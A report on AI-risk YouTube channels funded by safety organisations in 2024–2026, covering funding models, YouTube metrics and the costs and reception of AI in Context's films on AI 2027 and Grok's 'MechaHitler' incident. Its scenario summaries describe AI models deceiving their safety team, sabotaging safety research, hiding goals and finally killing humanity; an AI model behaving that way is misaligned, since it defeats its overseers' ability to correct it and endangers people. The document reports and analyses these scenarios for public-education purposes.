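# AI risk YouTube channels from safety organizations and funded creators, 2024–2026

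## What these channels are and how YouTube measures them

AI-risk channels are YouTube channels for a general audience about how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and what people might do about it. Before 2024 the genre consisted mostly of one-person explainers, above all those of Robert Miles, who has made videos for about ten years, and of animation channels such as Rational Animations. Abramovitch reported in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that people in the field nearly always thought of Miles first when they had to name an AI safety YouTuber. From 2024 on, nonprofits worried about AI started their own channels, gave grants to independent video makers, trained new ones and paid for episodes on channels with millions of subscribers.

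AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI kills most or all people, or permanently takes control away from them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Developers train a model on data rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so it may pursue something other than what they intended. People can catch this error in a weak system and retrain it, but a superintelligence with the same error might foresee the correction and prevent it. Another worry is that a superintelligence that worked exactly as intended could give whoever controlled it more power than any government has had.

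Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Many AI researchers have signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) collected newer and blunter statements. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, thought a 10% risk of extinction was a "not unreasonable estimate". These are the views of prominent individuals and can't replace a survey. Five months before the Semafor article, The Washington Post had reported that most AI experts in universities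 and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, in an article that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Those experts thought the forecasts overrated existing technology and underrated the complexity of the real world.

### From elite institutions to the public

The same article best explains why the videos exist. For a decade, rich donors from the technology industry had paid nonprofits and grantees hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that extinction risk deserved serious attention. The money trained people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it had much less effect on public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk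 last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

The people behind the change gave the Post somewhat different reasons for it. Jeffrey Ladish, who left the AI company Anthropic and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control, had concluded that there was now plenty of research but too few people who could explain it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British nonprofit ControlAI, described a "massive awareness gap" and said the public gets much of its information from online creators. Ben Cumming of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute saw a political opening, because figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders had endorsed a shared declaration on AI policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Not all the videos dwell on those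 fears either, and some cover how fast AI is improving or an existing system that behaved in a way nobody expected.

By late 2026 the argument for reaching the public had become more specific. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) cites polls in which large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but argues that other issues matter more to them. Wiblin also argues that politicians fear public opinion, especially being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. If the US government made a race to superintelligence its top concern, Wiblin argues, it could stop the race fairly easily, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines. Those machines come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known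 locations.

This is broadly consistent with Seismic's finding, since a person can worry about extinction and still rank it below jobs. But if most people already agree that AI is moving too fast, a video gains little by persuading them of it again. It has to make them care more, and then their representatives have to notice. At most, view counts help measure the first step.

AI risk also got attention outside these channels. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X. One post in the thread had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. Heads of AI companies called for a pause in the same week. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group better known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, opened *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) by observing that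 AI "doomerism" was going mainstream. Any attempt to attribute a shift in opinion during 2026 to YouTube videos has to separate their effect from these other influences.

### Four arrangements

Organizations have had videos made in four ways, which differ in who pays, who decides what the video says, and who keeps the audience afterwards.

An organization can run its own channel. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems, runs AI in Context, whose first video adapted the scenario AI 2027. Messinger and Floyd, who launched the channel, said 80,000 Hours had spent more than a decade on newsletters, articles and "extremely lengthy podcasts", and that video was now needed. Palisade Research also has a video programme. An organization that runs its own channel controls the script and keeps the subscribers, but it pays the full cost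 and starts with hardly any viewers.

On an independent channel, the creator makes the decisions. Examples include Drew Spartz's Species and SciencePetr, which a former member of the team at Veritasium, one of the largest science channels on YouTube, started after some time at Palisade. Independent channels can earn money from advertisements and sponsors, but most of those that cover AI safety are not yet profitable and depend on donations, according to Abramovitch. SciencePetr's funding appeal on Manifund, *AI safety YouTube channel*, lists the creator's own time, editors, animators and travel as expenses.

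A funder can also back many creators at once, with money or training. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* favours applicants who already have a following and would cover AI safety regularly. Creators who receive funding must disclose it. The institute steers the subject matter but does not write the scripts. Since September 2026 it has given priority to content on the industry's "race-to-replace", on harms and incidents from advanced systems, and on loss of control. The Frame Fellowship brings creators to San Francisco for mentoring, studio space and funding. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its founder describes a shortage of capable communicators as the field's bottleneck.

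In a paid collaboration, the organization pays for a video on somebody else's channel, as ControlAI did with an episode of the science show SciShow. The organization reaches viewers who already trust the presenter, but they remain the presenter's audience afterward.

The categories overlap. SciencePetr, for example, is an independent channel, but it has a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and its maker learned the trade at a large channel and then worked for a nonprofit. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?* (Messinger, 2025) lists dozens of people and groups, many with ties to several others. The table below includes only the main launches. It begins with a film that the Future of Life Institute announced in a summer 2024 newsletter, *New $4 million grants program!*, and ends with the fellows introduced two years later in *Meet the Fellows*. Some dates are approximate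 because the makers did not publish exact ones.

| Date | Launch | Arrangement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | The channel Pindex releases a video with the actor Stephen Fry, which the Future of Life Institute helped to produce | Collaboration with an existing channel | Future of Life Institute |
| About autumn 2024 | Drew Spartz begins work on Species | Independent channel | Abramovitch |
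| 2025 | The Future of Life Institute opens its Digital Media Accelerator | Grant programme | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Mid-2025 | 80,000 Hours launches AI in Context | Organization's own channel | Messinger and Floyd |
| By December 2025 | Palisade Research starts a video programme | Organization's own channel | Messinger |
| By December 2025 | ControlAI supports a SciShow episode | Paid collaboration | Messinger |
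| January–March 2026 | First Frame Fellowship, 11 fellows | Training programme | *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* |
| 2026 | SciencePetr | Independent channel with a grant | Manifund |
| 7 September–15 November 2026 | Second Frame Fellowship, 14 fellows | Training programme | *Meet the Fellows* |

### How YouTube picks videos

YouTube's recommendation system largely determines how many people come across a video, whoever paid for it. Recommendations appear mainly on the homepage, in the "Up Next" list shown with a video, and in the feed of Shorts, YouTube's vertical short-form videos. YouTube bases homepage recommendations mainly on what a person has watched before, and Up Next recommendations mainly on the video now playing. It also uses searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, and surveys that ask people to rate what they watched, since people aren't always glad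 they watched a video.

The system combines this information about the viewer with data on the video's past performance. YouTube groups that data into three categories: appeal (whether people choose the video or ignore it when they see it), engagement (whether they keep watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoy it). Appeal depends mostly on the title and thumbnail, while engagement depends a good deal on the opening seconds, when many viewers decide whether to leave.

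YouTube often shows a video first to a channel's most loyal viewers and then, if they respond well, to people who know the channel less. YouTube states that the system uses fresh data for each video and does not rely on a channel's past results. This means that the first upload from an unknown AI risk channel can reach millions of people, and an expensive video can reach very few.

A video on a narrow topic may please everyone interested in it and still have a small audience. YouTube advises creators to frame a specialist subject around a common problem, for example by replacing a title about the economics of the coffee market with "Why Is Your Coffee So Expensive?" Ladish gave creators similar advice at a Frame event in Berkeley, telling them that people outside the field do not talk about "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that have come to pursue goals of their own) or know what the word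 means.

All of this comes from YouTube's own guidance for creators, which lists the signals but not how much each one counts.

### What the numbers count

YouTube changed how it counts views of Shorts in March 2025 and of long-form and live videos on 24 August 2026. It now counts a long-form or live view from the first frame, so a video that starts playing because someone's cursor rests on the thumbnail adds one to the total (YouTube, 2026). The old measure remains as the "engaged view", which requires the viewer to click or keep watching past the first few seconds. Search Engine Journal, in *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live*, expected public totals to rise as a result and noted that viewers get no separate figure for comparison. A long-form video's view counts from 2025 and late 2026 therefore measure slightly different things, and outsiders cannot convert one into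 the other.

*Watch time* is the total time viewers spent on a video, in hours or viewer-minutes. *Average view duration* is how long the average view lasts, in minutes or as a share of the video's length. After conversations with creators, Abramovitch assumed a share of 33% for channels that supplied no data.

Suppose two videos each have 100,000 views. One is 25 minutes long, and the average view lasts 10 minutes, or 40% of the video. The other is 4 minutes long, and the average view lasts 2 minutes, or 50%. The long video has about 16,700 hours of watch time, five times the short one's 3,300, even though the short one has a higher average percentage viewed. If each cost $10,000, both cost ten cents per view, but the long video cost 60 cents per hour watched and the short one $3.

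The percentage of a video that viewers watch is generally misleading in this way, because fewer people will sit through a long video than a short one. A commenter made this point on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, where the team had worried that viewers watched only about a third of each video. The commenter found the viewing time impressive when measured in minutes.

*Click-through rate* is the share of thumbnail showings, which YouTube calls impressions, that lead someone to watch. It excludes people who arrive from other websites. Half of all channels and videos have a rate between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*. The rate can fall because a video is reaching more people. In an example from YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics*, a video gets 10,000 impressions, mostly among loyal fans, at a rate of 9%. A week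 later it has 100,000 impressions and a rate of 3.5%, so total clicks have risen from 900 to 3,500. A high rate can be a bad sign if the title promised something the video does not contain, because people click but leave early, and YouTube then recommends the video less.

*CPM*, short for cost per mille, is what advertisers pay for a thousand showings of an advertisement. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives the example of a video with 5,000 views, of which 1,000 carry one advertisement and 500 carry two. That makes 2,000 showings, and the advertiser pays $7 in total, so the CPM is $3.50. The creator receives less than the CPM for each thousand views, because YouTube takes a share and many views carry no advertisement. RPM measures the creator's revenue per thousand views after YouTube's share. CPM also varies with the season and the viewers' country. People who fund AI-risk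 videos use the term more loosely, for the price of a thousand views, and judge a channel's cost against it as a rough market price for attention.

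## AI in Context's first video, an adaptation of AI 2027

80,000 Hours guessed that between 15,000 and 50,000 people would watch the first long-form video on its new channel, AI in Context. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), released on 9 July 2025, is about 35 minutes long and takes viewers through AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from unreliable assistant to superintelligence in about two and a half years. The video had 8.9 million views by December, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025).

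### The scenario

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after breaking with OpenAI in 2024, produced AI 2027. Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes in large part from a 2021 blog post that imagined the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander is one of AI 2027's five authors, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full time, Romeo Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland described these roles in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and thought the rewriting probably had a lot to do with the scenario's success.

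The story begins in mid-2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that is good at programming and uses it to speed up its own research. By early 2026, progress in AI software is one and a half times as fast as it would be with people alone. By early 2027, the systems can do nearly all the company's coding. China, which is well behind, steals the leading model and narrows the gap. An intelligence explosion follows, in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. Within about a year, this loop leads from automated coding to superintelligence.

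Meanwhile the systems become misaligned with their developers' intentions. At first they do things nobody wanted. Later they have goals of their own, and employees notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. The company carries on. An employee then quits and leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials has to vote on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

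The two endings branch from that vote. In the race ending, the AI designs its successor to share its goals. Companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to it, and robots build more robots. The United States and China agree to build chips that can run only an AI serving both countries, but both countries' AIs are misaligned and merge their aims. In 2030, once the AIs can survive without people, they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up part of its lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. The method works, although nobody has time to verify it, and the American AI reaches a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart.

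Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as detailed as possible while staying plausible. They wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, but they knew most of the details were improbable. Lifland recalls that they gave the specific goals the AI ends up with perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They thought the race ending was more likely than the slowdown, and included the slowdown partly so that readers would not think they were more certain of disaster than they were. For a while they tried to write a good ending that depended less on luck, but had trouble making one realistic.

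When work on AI 2027 began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the breakthrough was about 2027, meaning he thought it as likely as not to have happened by then. His median had moved later by the time AI 2027 was published. He and his co-authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with thinking that the breakthrough would probably come later.

### From a website to a film

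Messinger and Floyd wanted the channel's first video to be something people would watch without knowing or trusting its creators. They thought a story would need less trust than a video on why AI might threaten human survival.

The film keeps nearly all of the plot. Video Highlight's summary, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, includes the official description and chapter times and lists the successive models by name. Agent-3 runs as 200,000 copies that do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed. It learns to deceive its users, and as it gets better at lying, the safety team believes its behaviour is improving. Agent-4 surpasses people at AI research, and a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. The scenario takes up nearly 23 minutes, including four minutes for the race ending and less than two and a half for the slowdown ending.

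The film leaves out most of the numbers in AI 2027. The website shows a panel of forecasts beside the story, and its supplements explain the reasoning about computing power, timelines, the speed of the intelligence explosion, the AI's goals, and security. None of the film's 17 chapters is about these supplements. The film begins instead with a short introduction to AI in 2025, which explains how AGI differs from a calculator or Google Maps. It also has four sidebars, which together last just under five minutes. One compares feedback loops in AI research to the early spread of COVID-19, when infections doubled while the totals still looked small. Another, the longest, explains how training can produce an AI that treats human safety as a constraint to get around. There is also an interview with Kokotajlo.

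Most of the video's doubts about the scenario come at the end. At 26 and a half minutes, Floyd pauses the story to say that he is sceptical events will follow this exact course, but argues that the forces behind it already exist. The film then covers the objections that full automation might not arrive until 2031 or later and that aligning AI might be much harder than the slowdown ending implies. Floyd also points out that even in the good ending, a committee of fewer than a dozen people controls most of the Earth's resources. The video's description includes a link to Kokotajlo's announcement that the median forecast had moved to 2028 and a question for viewers about what makes them sceptical.

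This order suits a story, but the average view lasts only 29% of the film, or about ten minutes. At that point, China has only just realized the importance of the race, and the film doesn't discuss how seriously to take the scenario until more than 15 minutes later. Some people leave at once and others stay to the end, but a great many viewers must have seen some of the scenario and none of the caveats.

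Floyd tells viewers who keep watching that companies should be barred from building superhuman AI until they can make it safe and democratically accountable, and asks them to learn about the subject and discuss it with people they know. The video's description adds a careers guide, a job board, a two-hour course, a paid research training programme, advice for families, and a ControlAI tool for writing to American or British representatives in 60 seconds. The team later added an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is a lot to ask of viewers who came for a story, and Messinger admitted that the team wanted them to do something but wasn't sure what.

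The job board drew the sharpest complaint. An academic who had once co-written a report with OpenAI researchers followed the links soon after the video's release and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The academic estimated that if 1% of viewers thought about changing careers, tens of thousands of people would reach the board this way, and objected that safety staff at such companies had often ended up helping them ship products and look trustworthy. 80,000 Hours told another critic that its policy was not to list jobs developing capabilities at the leading companies, only jobs that it thought could contribute meaningfully to safety. That policy does not answer the academic's objection, which was about the safety jobs. The academic proposed keeping these jobs from the top of the list in the week of a release and flagging them as high-risk.

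### Nine weeks of production

Messinger was the executive producer and Floyd the presenter. Phoebe Brooks directed and produced the video, wrote it with Floyd, and edited it with Sam Watkins and Daniel Recinto. Brooks comes from the film world and Floyd used to act, which partly explains why the video looks more like cinema than YouTube. Messinger calls the cinematic style "kind of a lucky accident", because the team was aiming for something like the explainers of the news site Vox.

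Production took about nine weeks. The team spent hardly any time choosing the subject, three to four weeks on the outline and script, three days filming, and four and a half weeks editing before the launch.

Writing limits how many videos the team can make. The team looks for stories that can convey technical points, rather than topics to explain. Each script needs research, a strong opening, a plot and places for the technical material. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on the drafts. The team was still changing the script at the last minute on each of its first two videos, and had to refilm some parts or record new narration. By the end of 2025 it was trying to hire writers.

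For the shoot, the team rents a studio and hires a director of photography, a lighting chief, a sound operator and assistants. It films on cinema cameras and records interviews separately, often by video call. A typical round of editing brings more than 200 comments, from notes that a cut feels too fast to suggestions to reshoot a whole section. The editors maintain several versions at once for colleagues, graphics artists and outside reviewers.

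YouTube lets creators test titles and thumbnails by showing different versions to different viewers, and the team kept changing both in the days and weeks after launch. Messinger considers this crucial. The team likes to publish on a Wednesday so that it has a couple of working days to react.

Nine weeks can seem slow to people who think AGI may be close. A reader asked Messinger whether expensive, slow productions made sense for people with that view. Messinger replied that averaging more than three months per video seemed bad given the weight they put on short timelines, and that they had not decided whether to aim for about one video a week.

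### The cost of an hour of attention

The film cost about $50,000 directly and took about 450 hours of staff time. Messinger puts the total at about $160,000, after "some assumptions" about staff time, which implies about $110,000 for staff, or roughly $244 an hour. Messinger does not give the formula, but a rate that high presumably includes more than wages.

Another account gives a total of $126,000. If the direct costs and hours worked are the same, this leaves $76,000 for staff, or about $169 an hour. The $34,000 gap between the two totals most likely comes from using different hourly rates for the team's time.

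By December 2025 viewers had spent about 1.4 million hours watching. Dividing $160,000 by 1.4 million gives $0.114, which Messinger rounds to 11 cents per hour. The table shows how much the hourly figure depends on what one counts.

| Costs included | Total | Cost per view | Cost per watch hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs only | $50,000 | 0.6 cents | 3.6 cents |
| Direct costs, staff time at about $169 an hour | $126,000 | 1.4 cents | 9 cents |
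| Direct costs, staff time at about $244 an hour | $160,000 | 1.8 cents | 11.4 cents |

Even the highest figure is very low, but it was calculated after the film became a hit. If the film had reached 50,000 views, the top of the team's expected range, with the same average view duration, it would have had about 7,900 watch hours at roughly $20 each. 80,000 Hours was prepared to pay around that rate when it started. Anyone who budgets for a similar film at 11 cents an hour is assuming that it will also be a hit.

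The cost per hour of viewing has also kept falling, because the money is already spent and people are still watching. The film passed 10 million views by March 2026 and had about 10.8 million in mid-June, before YouTube began counting views from the first frame. If the later views were as long as the earlier ones, an hour now costs about 9 cents, based on Messinger's total. The value of that hour is much less certain, since Messinger's estimates of it relative to an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website differ by a factor of 100.

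The film also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, one for every 45 views. It received 363,000 likes and 35,000 comments, and likes made up 97.3% of all likes and dislikes. Some commenters guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because the presentation seemed too perfect.

### Why so many people watched

Messinger gives many explanations for the film's success. It tells a story, so people want to know what happens next. It looks expensive, opens strongly and ends with some emotional weight. Floyd is charming, knows the subject and has considered opinions about it. The film cites serious researchers. 80,000 Hours promoted it to a newsletter list of 500,000, other creators pointed their viewers to it, and the team kept improving the title and thumbnail.

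All of this is plausible, but the team can't say how much each part contributed. The only controlled comparisons were the title and thumbnail tests. Those compared ways of presenting the same film, so they don't show whether it would have done as well with cheaper lighting.

The best evidence suggests that the video did well because of its subject. Messinger notes that a BBC World Service video about AI 2027 did unusually well for the BBC, and that one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her channel's average. AI in Context's second video, which the same team made on another subject at a slightly higher cost, had less than a third of the first one's views by December, though it had been out for three months less. Messinger picked the BBC and Yoganathan videos as successes, and many other AI 2027 videos may have drawn few viewers, but three channels with quite different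 styles still did unusually well with the same story.

The newsletter probably mattered less than its size suggests. Only 4% of the film's traffic, about 356,000 views, came from outside YouTube, including clicks on links in group chats and on social media. The newsletter may have helped by giving YouTube early data on who watched the film. Messinger notes that the click-through rate rose over time and infers that the people YouTube found liked the film more than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. But that rate excludes anyone who followed a link from the newsletter, so it doesn't directly compare the two groups. Better thumbnails could also have raised it.

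Messinger also lists what mattered less, labeling these as guesses: subscriber numbers, a regular schedule, links from other people, and a completely satisfying story arc. This may be the most useful part of the list for funders because it suggests that a channel can succeed without first spending years building an audience, though it is based on two videos.

### A story without an argument

Matt Reardon wrote a critique of the film in which, according to Messinger, he mostly complained that it did not make an argument. Messinger and Floyd had chosen AI 2027 because they thought a story would demand less trust from viewers than an argument. A reader of their launch announcement had the opposite intuition, objecting that viewers can examine an argument's premises and reject one, but can only decide whether to believe a forecaster who says China will steal a model in February 2027.

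Both can be right, because they are talking about different kinds of trust. People will watch a story by strangers for half an hour, which is what the team needed from a new channel, but they may not believe it. The film's sidebars on feedback loops and on how misalignment happens contain pieces of an argument. They explain how such things could come about, but give a viewer little help in judging how likely they are, or why they should happen in 2027 rather than 2047.

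80,000 Hours came to a view close to Reardon's. Its *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), which introduced the channel's third video, described the first two as circling the big idea "without hitting it head-on". For the third, the team decided to go through that idea from start to finish: the argument that the present course towards superintelligent AI will kill everyone.

The story may also put off the people it most needs to persuade. One critic showed the film to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. Some YouTube commenters similarly called the film too speculative, alarmist, or too ready to believe in the abilities of language models. Messinger lists these complaints without answering them. Although 97.3% of the film's ratings were positive, people who give up on a channel after two minutes often don't leave a rating.

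### The missing caveats

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter on the retrospective, who thought the film should have stated three caveats prominently: that the conclusions of AI 2027 depend on its authors' intuitions, that critics of the forecasting model say its structure largely determines the result whatever the data, and that the forecast relies on a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

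The graph shows the *time horizon* of successive models, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. The horizon had been growing exponentially, and the forecasters extended the trend. The commenter cited Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who called it misguided to predict future AI abilities from this graph. The commenter also cited the research writer Nathan Witkin, who found that METR's method had too many compounding errors to support meaningful conclusions.

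The commenter is right about the intuitions, and AXRP's interview provides stronger support for the point than the comment did. Lifland says that the timelines forecasts came relatively late in the project and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. The year came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024, so the METR graph can't be its source. METR first published the graph in March 2025, a few weeks before the scenario. Discrediting the graph removes evidence that the authors added later, but leaves the original guess by somebody with a good record. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* recommended the report largely on this basis, citing Kokotajlo's earlier predictions, Lifland's standing as a forecaster and dozens of war games.

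The AI Futures Project has since conceded a good deal about the graph and the model. In its second forecast update of 2026, it wrote that predicting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to take over a company's programming, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards, and this alone can produce vastly different dates.

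The project now prefers to base its predictions on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that the current uplift is 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once the uplift reaches 20. That part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift is only 1.2, the upper end of what one METR study found (though METR thought the study's numbers were too low), it has to grow from 0.2 to 19. That takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, so changing this one guess moves the date by a year.

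The uplift method, the time horizons and a third method based on revenue all gave similar dates. The authors found this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously preferred inputs that confirmed their views. The commenter's second caveat therefore still applies to the newer model, although its authors are now much more open about it than the filmmakers were.

The commenter also thought the film overstates how much experts agree. In the film, experts disagree about when AI will transform the world, not about whether it will. The commenter countered with a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. In a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median date for AGI was decades after 2027.

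These surveys are weaker evidence against the film's wording than they seem. The first covered one route to AGI, not whether anyone would reach it, and the second covered timing, on which the film acknowledges disagreement. Both are also old by the field's standards. But the film's wording does conceal the dispute over danger. Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have argued publicly that the AI safety movement misunderstands the risk, and someone can expect AGI soon and still think it will be fine.

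### The forecast at the end of 2026

Since the film came out, the forecasts behind it have moved later and then earlier again. Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was late 2029, more than two years after the scenario's date. Three months later it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and it has since moved slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project also found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, coding would be automated in mid-2027 instead of early 2027. Lifland was more cautious from the start. His median was 2030 when the project's model gave December 2028, and he thinks the later date now looks better.

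The authors also graded the scenario's details. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is about seven months, close to the six months in the scenario. But China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, so the section "China Wakes Up" was wrong. The film has a chapter of nearly three minutes with the same title, and the contest between the two countries was one of the things YouTube commenters disliked. The scenario was also too optimistic about security at the leading companies. Its biggest error was about public attention. AI has become no more prominent on the survey question the authors chose to measure this, although they suspect the question was a poor choice.

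The strongest evidence for the film's central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, came in November 2026, when METR reported on whether this was happening at Anthropic. The team spent 11 weeks on internal test results, data on computing power and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

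The estimated speed-up is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Tasks with clear answers may not represent messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

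Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's result as several months ahead of AI 2027. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI.) AI 2027's own authors, however, found that reality is running behind the scenario. The scenario's number and METR's measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether reality is ahead or behind. The scenario's factor of 1.5 for early 2026 compares software progress with what people could do alone, while METR's factor of 2 compares a company's overall progress on tests with its own pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

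Even a cautious reading counts against critics who thought the loop itself was fanciful. *Superintelligence?*, a critique of the film on a University of Texas computer science site, called it "wildly speculative" and cited two obstacles: the difficulty of giving models enough context, and a plateau in computing power. Computing power does not appear to have plateaued as of late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, and also that these abilities were getting harder to measure. The measurement problem gives some support to people who distrusted the METR graph, though hardly in the direction they had in mind.

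All of this evidence concerns the first half of the film, in which AI learns to do research and the research speeds up. The second half depends on an AI acquiring its own goals, hiding them from its developers and getting the chance to act on them. METR's estimate of research speed has no bearing on that, and the authors' estimate of 10% or 20% for the particular goals in their story is still the kind of judgement the commenter wanted viewers to know about.

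## AI in Context's later videos

When 80,000 Hours released its second long film, around October 2025, the first already had 6 million views. The team suspected that this success had been "lightning in a bottle" and predicted a "huge regression to the mean" for the second. It kept the expensive look, the storytelling and the length of 35 to 40 minutes, all of which it suspected had helped, but this time it had to write its own story instead of adapting one by forecasters and a popular blogger. The film was partly an experiment, which could show whether the team depended on other people's stories but not which of the unchanged features mattered.

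### A news story as a lesson about training

*If You Remember One AI Disaster, Make It This One* is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 July 2025, the day before AI in Context's first film came out, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". This went on for about 16 hours. The team wanted a well-known story that would let it discuss loss of control, concentration of power, xAI's safety record and the race between companies.

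The film explains training early on. Summyt's *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, a time-stamped summary of the film, says that xAI wanted a politically neutral chatbot but had trained Grok on internet text that had biases of its own. Developers can correct a model by training it further. They can also edit its *system prompt*, the written instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, which is faster and cheaper but leaves the model itself unchanged. xAI kept editing the prompt. Then a version it had shelved went live without the company noticing, and this version encouraged politically incorrect claims. Users goaded Grok into increasingly extreme posts, and it praised Hitler at one point and condemned him as a genocidal monster at another.

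80,000 Hours points out that the accidental prompt was surprisingly similar to the one xAI meant to use. If a small change in wording can cause an incident like this, the developer doesn't really know what its instructions will do.

About a third of the way through the 39-minute film, Floyd turns to what the failure implies for more powerful systems and compares Grok with Microsoft's earlier chatbots Tay and Sydney. The incident is good evidence that a leading company had poor control of its product, and xAI still launched its next model, Grok 4, that same week. It is weaker evidence for the danger in the channel's first film, where an AI hides its goals from its developers, because Grok hid nothing and mostly went along with the people provoking it. The incident better illustrates the risk of concentrated power, because Musk controlled both the company that trained the chatbot and the network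 it posted on.

The film spends more than three minutes on Musk's history as an advocate of caution. In 2015 he pledged $10 million for AI safety research. He fell out with Google's Larry Page over the subject, tried to stop Google from buying the AI company DeepMind, and helped found OpenAI as a counterweight. But at xAI he demanded extreme speed. The company built a supercomputer in 122 days and received one of the worst safety ratings among the leading developers. This history helps the film's argument more than a simple villain would, because if someone who feared AI that much still cut corners once he was competing, the pressure to do so is probably strong for everyone.

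Some YouTube commenters thought the film was too generous to Musk, perhaps for legal reasons, or too ready to accept that nobody at xAI had intended Grok's behaviour. Others found it too harsh, or "woke". Messinger thought the two complaints were balanced and noticed very few angry viewers. Complaints from both sides suggest that the film reached people with different politics, though they don't prove that it judged Musk correctly.

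### Under a third of the views, at a slightly higher cost

The second film took about 11 weeks, two more than the first. Its direct costs rose from $50,000 to $64,000 because crews and studios cost more in the San Francisco Bay Area than in London and the team spent more on travel and props. Messinger later thought some of the props unnecessary. The staff costs are less certain because Messinger assumed the film took the same 450 hours as the first and did not ask the team again.

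| By December 2025 | First film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average view duration | 29% | 35% |
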